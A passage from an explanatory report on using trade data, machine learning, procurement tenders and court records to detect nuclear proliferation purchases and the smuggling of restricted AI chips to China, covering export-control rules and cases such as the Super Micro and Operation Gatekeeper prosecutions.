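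In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, the model flagged 46. Analysts checked them in about an hour and rejected only two. They then noticed that one ship had carried several of the flagged consignments, investigated the rest of its cargo and circulated their findings within two days of the goods' arrival. This was faster than in the Iranian cases, where indictments came years later, but too late to stop the goods, which had already reached the country whose weapons programme the analysts were studying.

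To find new companies, the project used an autoencoder, a model that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. Engineers trained it on shipments by companies with no reported link to the country's weapons programme, so it learned to reconstruct ordinary trade accurately. They then ran it on all 4.3 million records. A poor reconstruction meant the shipment was unlike those in the training data. Analysts looked for unfamiliar companies whose shipments produced reconstruction errors as large as those of known buyers, and found 50 new leads.

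One lead was a company about half an hour from a research laboratory and an enrichment plant. It had imported lathes, ball bearings, heat exchangers and valves, but the analysts found nothing about its business online or in company registers. It had no recorded trade with any known buyer, so the manual search had missed it. The United States later took action against two of its foreign suppliers.

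The autoencoder may have learned to treat some illicit purchases as normal, because its training data included the shipments of any illicit buyers who were still unknown. This problem is hard to avoid. The model can also flag innocent trade, such as a hospital's first order for an unusual scanner.

During the project, the US government added to the Entity List at least ten of the companies that C4ADS had identified. Six came from the manual search in Pakistan and four from the autoencoder. This is evidence that the methods can find companies that matter to export-control officials. But officials may have had their own information, and Arterburn and colleagues do not say whether C4ADS's findings prompted any of the listings. They also do not say how many of the autoencoder's other 46 leads proved innocent, or how many illicit companies it missed.

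Arterburn and colleagues left a test on continuously updated data for future work, and NTI's project page, *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data*, describes no such test. The pilot report predicts that one day "it may be impossible for a proliferator to evade detection". Its results do not support so strong a claim, and the report also warns that governments may restrict access to their trade data. Pakistan's records were unusually open, while data for many other countries are missing or late. Godsey and Lincy found that one leading service received most of its foreign records after about two months.

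### What happened after the listings

Margolin and Bukharin (2020) reported that C4ADS had spent several months watching Pegasus, a trading company in the Emirates, and NESTACC, one of its Pakistani customers. The US government put both on the Entity List in March 2020. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* used trade data and company registers to trace what the two did next.

Pegasus kept shipping to NESTACC until July 2021, 16 months after the listing. In May 2020 a new company, Odyssey, obtained a business licence in the Emirates. One of its shareholders was the registered manager of Pegasus. Odyssey briefly supplied NESTACC, then sent more than 80 shipments to Genesis, a Pakistani company that shared a building and an executive with NESTACC. The United States listed Odyssey in February 2022. The next month another company, Taantu, appeared in the Emirates, and it sent Genesis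 more than 40 shipments in the second half of 2022. As of June 2023 neither Taantu nor Genesis was on the list.

The listings did not end the purchases, but they made the buyers set up new companies and change suppliers, which must have taken time and money. The Wisconsin Project recommends that officials also target the people behind the companies, since the same few individuals reappeared each time. The replacements were visible in the trade data because Taantu's only recorded customer was Genesis. A more careful network would have given Taantu some ordinary customers as well. The U.S. Commerce Department (2025) added six more Pakistani firms to the list in March of that year for contributing to nuclear activities outside IAEA inspection.

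### Learning from honest exporters

Customs authorities have better data than C4ADS because they can see which shipments had licences. *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods*, a paper by Nelson in the World Customs Journal, proposes using this data to train a separate random forest for each controlled product.

For maraging steel, a customs service would collect past exports that companies had declared as controlled and see which HS codes the companies had used. Nelson's example codes, which come from a commercial trade-data site, include one for food preparations. The service would drop the rarely used codes, then collect uncontrolled shipments under the remaining ones. A model would learn to separate controlled from uncontrolled shipments by value, weight, quantity, code and destination. If it later flagged an unlicensed shipment as similar to maraging steel, officials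 could ask the exporter about it.

Nelson calls the paper a theoretical exercise, and he did not test the model on real data. The model should catch careless exporters more reliably than smugglers, because it is trained on data from companies that declared their goods truthfully. A smuggler could describe the steel as something else and adjust the price and quantity to match, leaving few signs for the model to detect. The model would also detect controlled goods rather than illicit buyers, so it would not flag a licensed sale to a false customer, such as the sale of the transducers that went through Shanghai.

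Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory objected to judging each record separately, because a programme can buy what it needs in many innocent-looking orders. Their preliminary alternative, presented in *Signatures of Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, draws companies as points and shipments as lines between them, then estimates how many changes would turn one network into another. A new network that closely resembles a known illicit one deserves attention. In *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, Lee, Lim and Yim later applied machine learning to trade data to assess proliferation risks from nuclear power development. That could help analysts decide which countries to study, but finding an illicit shipment is a different task.

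### Why there are so many false alarms

Any such search has to find a few illicit shipments among many legal ones. In an invented example, a country has four million trade records, of which 40 are illicit. A test catches 90 per cent of the illicit shipments and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the legal ones.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit shipments | 36 | 4 | 40 |
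| Legitimate shipments | about 4,000 | about 3,996,000 | 3,999,960 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the test's alarms is real, even though the test sounds excellent. If an analyst needed a day to investigate each alarm, the whole list would take about 18 years, most of it spent on companies that had done nothing wrong.

In the pilot, 44 of the random forest's 46 alarms were correct, but its targets were much more common than illicit shipments are in the invented example. The model searched for companies already on a list, and at least one in every 140 shipments in that batch involved such a company, compared with one illicit shipment in 100,000 in the example. Even if the example's test wrongly flagged legitimate shipments as rarely as the pilot's model did that week, it would produce about 1,300 false alarms.

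To help the model learn, Nelson proposes adding artificial examples of controlled shipments until the data contains as many controlled shipments as uncontrolled ones. This is a common technique, but a model that performs well on balanced data can still overwhelm customs officers with false alarms when they use it on real trade. They would need to test it on data in which controlled shipments are as rare as they are in practice.

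A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If it kept 90 per cent of the real alarms and removed 99 per cent of the false ones, about 32 illicit shipments and 40 legitimate ones would remain, few enough for analysts to investigate them all. ITFA (2025), a trade-finance association, similarly recommends combining several automated methods with manual checks to detect dual-use goods. The second check has to use different evidence, because if both checks rely on the exporter's description of the goods, a single false description can get past both. Company registers and addresses are more useful here, which is partly why C4ADS's analysts spent so much time on them.

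### What suppliers see first

In October 2006 a Pakistani trading company asked a large European manufacturer for vacuum pumps and repair kits. It sent the same request to several of the firm's sales agents in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It also sent the German office a request for different pumps and kits. Two days later a company in Dubai sent that second request, word for word, to the firm's offices in Germany and Singapore.

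Each agent saw one ordinary enquiry. But the manufacturer had told its agents to forward suspicious enquiries to a central export-control office, which immediately saw the repetition. The office suspected the goods were for Pakistan's centrifuges, told the agents not to reply and informed the authorities. Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009) note in *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* that the items in such enquiries often aren't on any control list, so checking the product alone would not have been enough.

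No customs database could have revealed this attempt, because no goods moved. That is the main reason a refused order can be more useful than a customs entry. The authorities can learn of it before any sale, and it shows what a programme is short of. It also usually contains the real specification, whereas a customs description can be vague or false.

The manufacturer also had a better chance of spotting smugglers, though still a small one. It estimated that fewer than one in a thousand of the enquiries it received came from smugglers. Its staff could ask customers what the pumps were for and judge whether the answer made technical sense. An analyst looking at four million customs entries can rarely do either.

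Tips from companies also have gaps, because they depend on suppliers that recognise the goods and are willing to lose a sale. The owners of H+H wanted Iraq's money, and the transducer maker's sales manager in Shanghai took part in the scheme. But Leybold, which had bid to build Iraq's uranium foundry, later adopted a policy of consulting the government about doubtful orders and refusing them if the doubts remained, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. A buyer whom one firm turns away can still try a less careful competitor, and the trading companies that approached the vacuum manufacturer were still looking for equipment in 2007 and 2008.

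At that point customs data become more useful, because analysts have a name to search for. C4ADS needed a list of 55 known buyers to find the 46 suspicious ones, and a refused enquiry can add a buyer to that kind of list before any government has named it. If the trader then finds another supplier, shipment records may show who sold the pumps and who else in Pakistan is buying from that supplier.

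## What do licences and customs data show about AI chips?

C4ADS, the research group that searched Pakistan's imports for nuclear buyers, has also searched trade records for AI chips. In September, C4ADS (2026) reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in Chinese procurement records. A single purchase in an American smuggling case cost $10.8 million, so the 50 shipments can only be a small part of the trade.

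Public records miss most other AI chip shipments because customs codes don't identify the chip and governments keep many of the detailed entries secret. Licence files leave out most sales to Southeast Asia before November 2026, because those sales needed no licence and no official checked the buyer.

### From Taiwan to the data centre

Nvidia designs its accelerators and pays the chipmaker TSMC to produce the high-end ones in Taiwan, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. TSMC or a packaging company then mounts the processor and its memory on a common base. Any accounting of chip stocks would have to start with how many chips TSMC made for each customer, which TSMC knows but outsiders cannot see.

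The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks made by chip factories and packagers, which must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless certain conditions are met. These checks concern the company that ordered the chip, so they reveal little about who will eventually use it.

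*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes that chips can take from Nvidia. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers from builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, or buy through distributors. There are only a few large distributors, and they rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and scattered around the world.

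Each sale and shipment of AI chips leaves the same kinds of paperwork as the gauges from Ohio did, and the servers also have serial numbers. But each company normally sees only the sale it took part in. Nvidia knows which server builder bought the chips, the builder knows which distributor bought the server, and a reseller in Kuala Lumpur may be the only company that knows who collected it. Avellar and Grunewald judge that it is infeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail because too many firms in too many countries hold the records.

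The United States applies its licensing rules to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are, but it collects export declarations only for goods leaving the United States. If a server containing these chips goes from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia, Taiwanese and Malaysian customs have entries for it, but the United States has none.

When a server does leave from the United States, American agencies can read the exporter's declaration but outsiders cannot, as with the gauges. Avellar and Grunewald give commercial and national-security reasons for the secrecy. A competitor could use the declarations to learn a company's customers and prices. As a result, an independent auditor would need special access to check a chip's route, and that access does not yet exist.

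Data centre staff log deliveries and keep an inventory of their racks. The inventory is the only record in the chain that shows where a chip is now, and it belongs to the operator. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from a small class of pre-approved data centres, but its general record-keeping rules don't cover inventories. Its licence and export files can show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many it still has.

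### What the customs codes cover

A bare processor is usually declared under HS code 8542.31, which covers processors and controllers of every kind, including those used in phones, cars and washing machines. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses this code as a stand-in for AI chips and counts $304 billion of world imports in 2023, but that total doesn't separate accelerators from the other chips.

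Complete AI servers are also hard to identify in customs data, because heading 8471 covers computers from cheap laptops to the most expensive AI systems. Tom's Hardware notes that Taiwan's public trade tool reports exports only by heading, so one figure includes both notebooks and Nvidia's own servers. Even a longer code would not separate a restricted H100 from a slower chip that anyone may buy. The American control list does separate them, with category 3A090 for restricted chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, but a Malaysian import entry need not include either category.

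Filtering by price should work better for AI chips than it did for pressure transducers. A server with eight accelerators sells for roughly a quarter of a million dollars, and few other computers cost as much. An analyst with shipment-level records could exclude most laptops and ordinary servers by discarding everything under $100,000 per unit. A smuggler can defeat this filter by declaring a low value, or by sending the accelerator boards separately and calling them spare parts. The filter also fails on national totals, as it did with gauges.

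### When a sale needed a licence

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) amended the controls a year later and has changed them several times since. Buyers in China have needed a licence throughout. For buyers elsewhere, the requirement has depended on their location and ownership.

The table uses Malaysia as an example. It leaves out buyers on the Entity List, who face separate restrictions.

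| In force from | Buyer in China | Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia | Malaysian-owned buyer in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed, refused by default | Generally no licence | No licence |
| November 2023 | Licence needed, refused by default | Licence needed | No licence |
| January 2026 | Licence needed; some chips considered case by case | Licence needed, refused by default | No licence |
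| 19 November 2026 | As in January 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The 2023 amendment also added licence requirements for many countries, which then included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences almost everywhere. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This left exporters unsure which earlier requirements still applied, and on 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that Chinese-owned buyers abroad still needed a licence.

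Suppose a distributor sold 100 servers to a newly registered Malaysian company in 2025. If the company was Malaysian-owned, the distributor did not need a licence, so BIS received no end-user statement and no licensing officer asked whether the company had a data centre or enough electricity to run the servers. If a Chinese parent secretly owned the company, the sale did need a licence, but nobody would apply for one until someone discovered the parent. By contrast, the pressure transducers that reached Iran through Shanghai left licence files, although the customers named in them were false.

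The law left sellers to find out who owned their customers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their products unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert them. Under BIS guidance, warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and a seller may not deliberately avoid finding out. A careful seller would therefore look into a customer's ownership, though a careless one could accept a local address. A lawyer who advises companies in the region told The Economist that Chinese firms could get restricted chips fairly easily by setting up local subsidiaries. Ownership is also disputed in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025.

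A Chinese company could also rent access to chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 official opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy accelerators without a licence and rent them to a customer in Beijing. The rental would not appear in customs records because only data crossed the border.

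### The two rules of 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced automatic refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export the Nvidia H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China. To qualify for this review, the exporter must certify a long list of facts. Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The exporter must also describe how the buyer will secure the site and screen its own customers, and must list remote users from China and seven other places.

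An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of each shipment before it leaves, and the easier review covers only exports from the United States. A legally sold H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States to reach China. This gives BIS a licence file and an export declaration for a chip that might otherwise never have entered the country. BIS expected 100 more applications a year, few enough for officials to read properly. But the accuracy of the list of remote users depends on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter.

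The rule of 19 November 2026 deals with both gaps in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. India, one of the three routes in C4ADS's shipment records, is not among the five.

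The rule also requires a licence anywhere in the world if the seller knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. It exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to make recommendations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers, which is less than a tenth of the number in a large cluster.

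Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings, because linked data centres count as one. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Operators already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

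Officials should learn much more from these applications about who buys the chips and who rents them, but the applications won't fill gaps in earlier records. To trace chips sold to Malaysia in 2024 or 2025, BIS would have to ask the sellers for their files and then follow each resale.

### What the national totals show

Trade statistics did show the surge in sales to Malaysia. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion worth of graphics processing units to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist. Almost $2 billion of that came in March. April set another record at $2.74 billion, bringing the total for the first four months to $6.45 billion, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). TrendForce's figures come from a Taiwanese news site, which found them in a social-media post citing official data,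 but they roughly agree with The Economist's.

TrendForce reports suspicions that Malaysia had become a transshipment point for China. The import totals fit that explanation, but they would have looked the same if all the chips had gone into Malaysian data centres. Malaysia was building many data centres, whose operators told The Economist that they followed American rules. Buyers also had reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in mid-May and would have limited what they could import.

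Comparing two countries' records can be more informative. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $250,000 per server, $3 billion would buy 12,000 servers with 96,000 accelerators in total, enough for nine large clusters.

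The mismatch is suggestive because a smuggler has good reason to mislead Malaysian customs, which might stop the goods, and less reason to mislead Chinese customs. But customs records often differ for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory sold ordinary servers to a dealer in Hong Kong who resold them in Shenzhen, China could record them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded them as exports to Hong Kong. The two countries may also have put the same machines under different codes. Such data can hardly support stronger wording than Juniewicz's "consistent with".

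Import totals are more useful for studying investment than for tracing chips, because they don't show which company received a particular server. The Federal Reserve (2026) has published monthly figures for world imports of AI-related goods, which help economists follow the growth of investment.

### Shipments that name the chip

Some exporters write "A100" on their customs entries. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, found that Etron Vietnam Technologies had sent consignments of eight and 16 Nvidia A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong in July and October 2024. It also found that Etron Vietnam was linked to a Chinese firm's website, and that a press article described Elb as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai. The seller and the buyer therefore seem to have belonged to the same Chinese corporate group.

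C4ADS had found a similar pattern in an earlier investigation with The New York Times. It used trade records to identify a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company had also shipped out similar hardware.

C4ADS's 2026 study found 50 shipments by searching trade records for chip names. They were worth $268,000 on average, about the price of one eight-accelerator server, so this looks like a trade in small lots. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and says its totals almost certainly understate the diversion. Its method also finds careless exporters more easily than careful ones, because a search for "A100" misses a shipment declared as "computer parts".

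In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport intercepted 72 servers containing advanced AI chips on their way to another Asian country. The shipper had declared them as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), an automated summary of news reports. The servers were worth $13 million, nearly as much as all 50 shipments that C4ADS had found in three years of records.

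Trade records can reveal much larger sales when the exporter has no reason to hide them. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year. The servers sold for about $300 million, more than 20 times the value of C4ADS's 50 shipments. The trade records listed them as PowerEdge XE9680s, a model that holds eight accelerators made by Nvidia or a competitor. If all of them were fully equipped, they contained 8,888 accelerators, enough for most of a large cluster.

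The United States has restricted chip exports to Russia since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but India did not join the sanctions, which is probably why the exporter used the real product name. Even entries this detailed normally give only the importing company, so an investigator could not tell from them whether the servers went to one building or twenty.

### Restricted chips in Chinese tenders

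Chinese public bodies often publish notices of what they want to buy, which let researchers study the trade from the buyer's side. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* draws on procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In these contracts, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million renminbi (about $1.7 million, or some $30,000 a chip). The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional dealers not authorised by Nvidia.

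The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for what it called a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely. It had not yet awarded the tender, so this shows demand rather than a completed sale.

A notice that names a restricted chip also does not show when the chip entered China. Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the 2022 rules and sold it legally to Chinese customers until the 2023 amendment covered it. A dealer could have imported those chips in early 2023 and sold them from stock three years later. The A100 has needed a licence since October 2022, so old stock is a less likely explanation for a 2025 A100 contract, though dealers also sell used equipment.

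Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, examined a much larger collection of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. The buyers often named Nvidia products in notices on official military procurement channels, and the purchases continued after successive rounds of American restrictions. Iran's Physics Research Center had used a university's name to hide its role from foreign suppliers. The Chinese buyers had less reason to hide because they bought from Chinese sellers who had already found ways to get the chips into the country.

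More recent notices include the H200. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a purchase in October 2026 by a university with close ties to the Chinese army. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026), published a week later, reports purchases by more than one listed university. The notices alone do not prove smuggling, because H200s can now enter China under licence and a dealer might have obtained them from a company with permission to import. Either smuggling or such a resale would mean that the controls had failed somewhere, since an exporter applying for a licence must certify that the deal breaks no end-user restrictions.

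Tenders have an advantage over customs entries because they name the institution that wants the chips and often the project they are for. The Indian tenders that connected suppliers to the Rare Materials Plant did the same. But the quantities are tiny. C4ADS's 56 chips would fill seven servers, and a large cluster needs 1,250 servers. The private companies that build most of China's big clusters don't have to publish their orders. And nobody can match four A100s in a Beijing contract with a shipment from Vietnam unless both records include serial numbers.

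### How these finds compare with the court cases

In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to court papers that The Wire China describes. Each board connects up to eight accelerators, so the order could have supplied 480 of them. In a Florida case, prosecutors said that smugglers had sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025, Fortune (2026) reports. If the chips in C4ADS's 50 shipments cost about as much each as those in its tenders, the shipments contained about 450 accelerators in total, roughly as many as each of these court cases involved.

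The total from all sources is far higher than C4ADS's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting and reached nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimated the true number at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. C4ADS's shipments come to well under one per cent of even the lowest of these figures. Some of the chips in Epoch AI's count come from allegations that no court has tested, including those in the case against three men linked to Super Micro, but the count would have to be several hundred times too high for the true figure to be as low as C4ADS's total.

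Even a good search of public records could have found little about Hao Global's purchase, so the difference does not mean that C4ADS searched badly. The company told Lenovo's compliance staff that the final user was in the United States, when the real buyer was in Shenzhen. On paper this was a domestic sale, so Lenovo needed no export licence and had no export declaration to file. A courier collected the boards from a distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Neither an export declaration nor a manifest for that flight would have been public.

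## How were the large chip smuggling cases discovered?

Prosecutors usually describe how a smuggling scheme worked in far more detail than how they discovered it. In most of the large AI chip cases, they have not publicly said what first raised suspicion. In one case the first warning was an anonymous tip, and in another it was a hardware company's questions about an email. Except where someone has pleaded guilty, the accounts of these schemes are allegations that a court may still reject.

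### Super Micro and the buyer in Southeast Asia

The largest case concerns Super Micro, a server maker in San Jose, California. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Super Micro put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun.

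A company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed the company's executives to place the orders and worked with brokers who had customers in China. The defendants and the executives then produced false records so that Super Micro would approve the sales. Nobody had a licence to send the servers to China.

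The department's $2.5 billion figure is for everything the buyer purchased, though press reports often describe all of it as diverted. The department alleges that "massive quantities" went to China but gives a value for only one period, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. At $250,000 per server, that would be about 2,000 servers with 16,000 accelerators, enough for a large cluster. Newer models cost more, so the real number may be lower.

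Much of the paperwork could have been accurate. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer elsewhere in Southeast Asia. An American export declaration for the first leg could truthfully have named Taiwan as the destination. After delivery, a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The most important false statement, about the end user, was in the buyer's papers and Super Micro's own files.

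Super Micro's compliance staff were supposed to check that statement, but one of the people allegedly deceiving them was a co-founder of the company. Questioning buyers is little use as a safeguard when the seller's own managers help them answer, as happened in the transducer scheme in Shanghai.

### How fake servers got through an audit

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team inspected the servers and counted 2,107, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China and that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas. The defendants had allegedly set out thousands of these replicas where the buyer claimed to be storing its purchases. According to the indictment, one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

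The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection. On 18 December 2025, the day before it was due, cameras in a rented warehouse recorded Sun and others preparing some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then stuck them on the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors say Sun later answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

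An audit of this kind compares the number of servers in the warehouse, and their serial numbers, with the sales records. If both match, nothing seems to be missing. Sihai Cheng removed the serial numbers from the transducers he sent to Iran, but Sun's group allegedly wanted inspectors to find serial numbers, because a serial number sticker on a dummy server made it look as if the real one had never left.

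Switching on a few machines would have exposed the dummies. It was also suspicious that the machines were in storage, because accelerators lose value as newer models appear, and a company that had spent billions of dollars on them would normally want them running. But a buyer could have claimed that its data centre was unfinished or had no electricity yet.

### When the investigation began

The hair-dryer recording can't have started the investigation. On 8 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that his department had been investigating the alleged violations "for over a year", which would mean it began before 8 December 2025, at least ten days before the recording. The Commerce Department's inspection may therefore have been part of an existing investigation.

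It is less clear whether the government was already suspicious before the August audit. Super Micro's staff may have had doubts and passed them on, or the audit may have been routine while the FBI worked from an informer, a bank report or an intercepted message. Nobody stopped the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly left in the spring, but charges followed about ten months later, much sooner than in Cheng's case.

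Prosecutors rely heavily on encrypted messages between the defendants, the buyer's executives and the brokers. In them, they discussed how many servers to order, how to deceive the compliance team and the American authorities, and where in China to deliver the machines. The delivery locations are especially valuable because the buyer had no reason to include them in its purchase orders and end-user papers. The department has not explained how investigators obtained the messages, and its March announcement doesn't give the locations.

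### What Sun admitted

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the government and to obstruct justice. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, implies that he pleaded on 8 October. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The October date is better supported, because Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reported the plea on 9 October from a court filing.

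Under the agreement, Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it, so he can help them reconstruct the scheme and perhaps say where the servers went. He is under home detention in New York, two of his bank accounts are frozen, and the court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

Sun's plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy, but not that Liaw or Chang did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains a fugitive. Their lawyers would have good reason to attack Sun's testimony, since he may hope to shorten his sentence by helping the prosecutors.

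### The charges involving Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced an earlier one and added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive who is also a fugitive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao ordered servers through companies he controlled to hide that they were for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and for customers in China. Prosecutors say he also helped pay for servers for Megaspeed and coordinated their shipment to China. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that one of the alleged recipients was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

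The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) called this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed had facilitated smuggling. The three defendants are Liaw, Chang and Shao. The March announcement did not name the Southeast Asian buyer, which may not have been Megaspeed, since Shao is accused of placing orders for Megaspeed under other companies' names.

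Nvidia had reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer. Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026) cites congressional testimony in which Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, said that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns. The lack of revenue alone was weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a legitimate new cloud company may have none before it has servers to rent out. The unclear ownership mattered more, because the licensing rules already treated Chinese-owned buyers differently.

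### Operation Gatekeeper in Houston

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Wire China notes that the argument over Trump's decision overshadowed the smuggling case. The case centred on Hao Global, the Texas company that bought the H100 boards from Lenovo.

Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had already pleaded guilty that October. According to the department's announcement, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods. They had also received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The transfers were much better evidence of who the real customers were than the sales papers, but exporters do not have to show customs their bank statements.

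The department also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong and others allegedly used buyers who claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. At American warehouses, workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming a nonexistent company, SANDKYAN. The shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts. A customs officer who opened a box to check it against the papers would not have seen Nvidia's name on the label.

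Prosecutors accused Yuan of helping to organise inspections of the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and of discussing a story that might persuade the authorities to release detained goods. American officials had therefore stopped at least some of the chips before they left the country. The announcement did not explain what had led officials to the goods. The guilty pleas by Hsu and his company do not settle the allegations against Gong and Yuan.

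### Janford Realtor in Tampa

Janford Realtor was a Florida company that, despite its name, had never handled a property deal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) accuses the two men who controlled it, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, of using it as a front company to buy accelerators. Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied some of them. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was in Tampa on a student visa.

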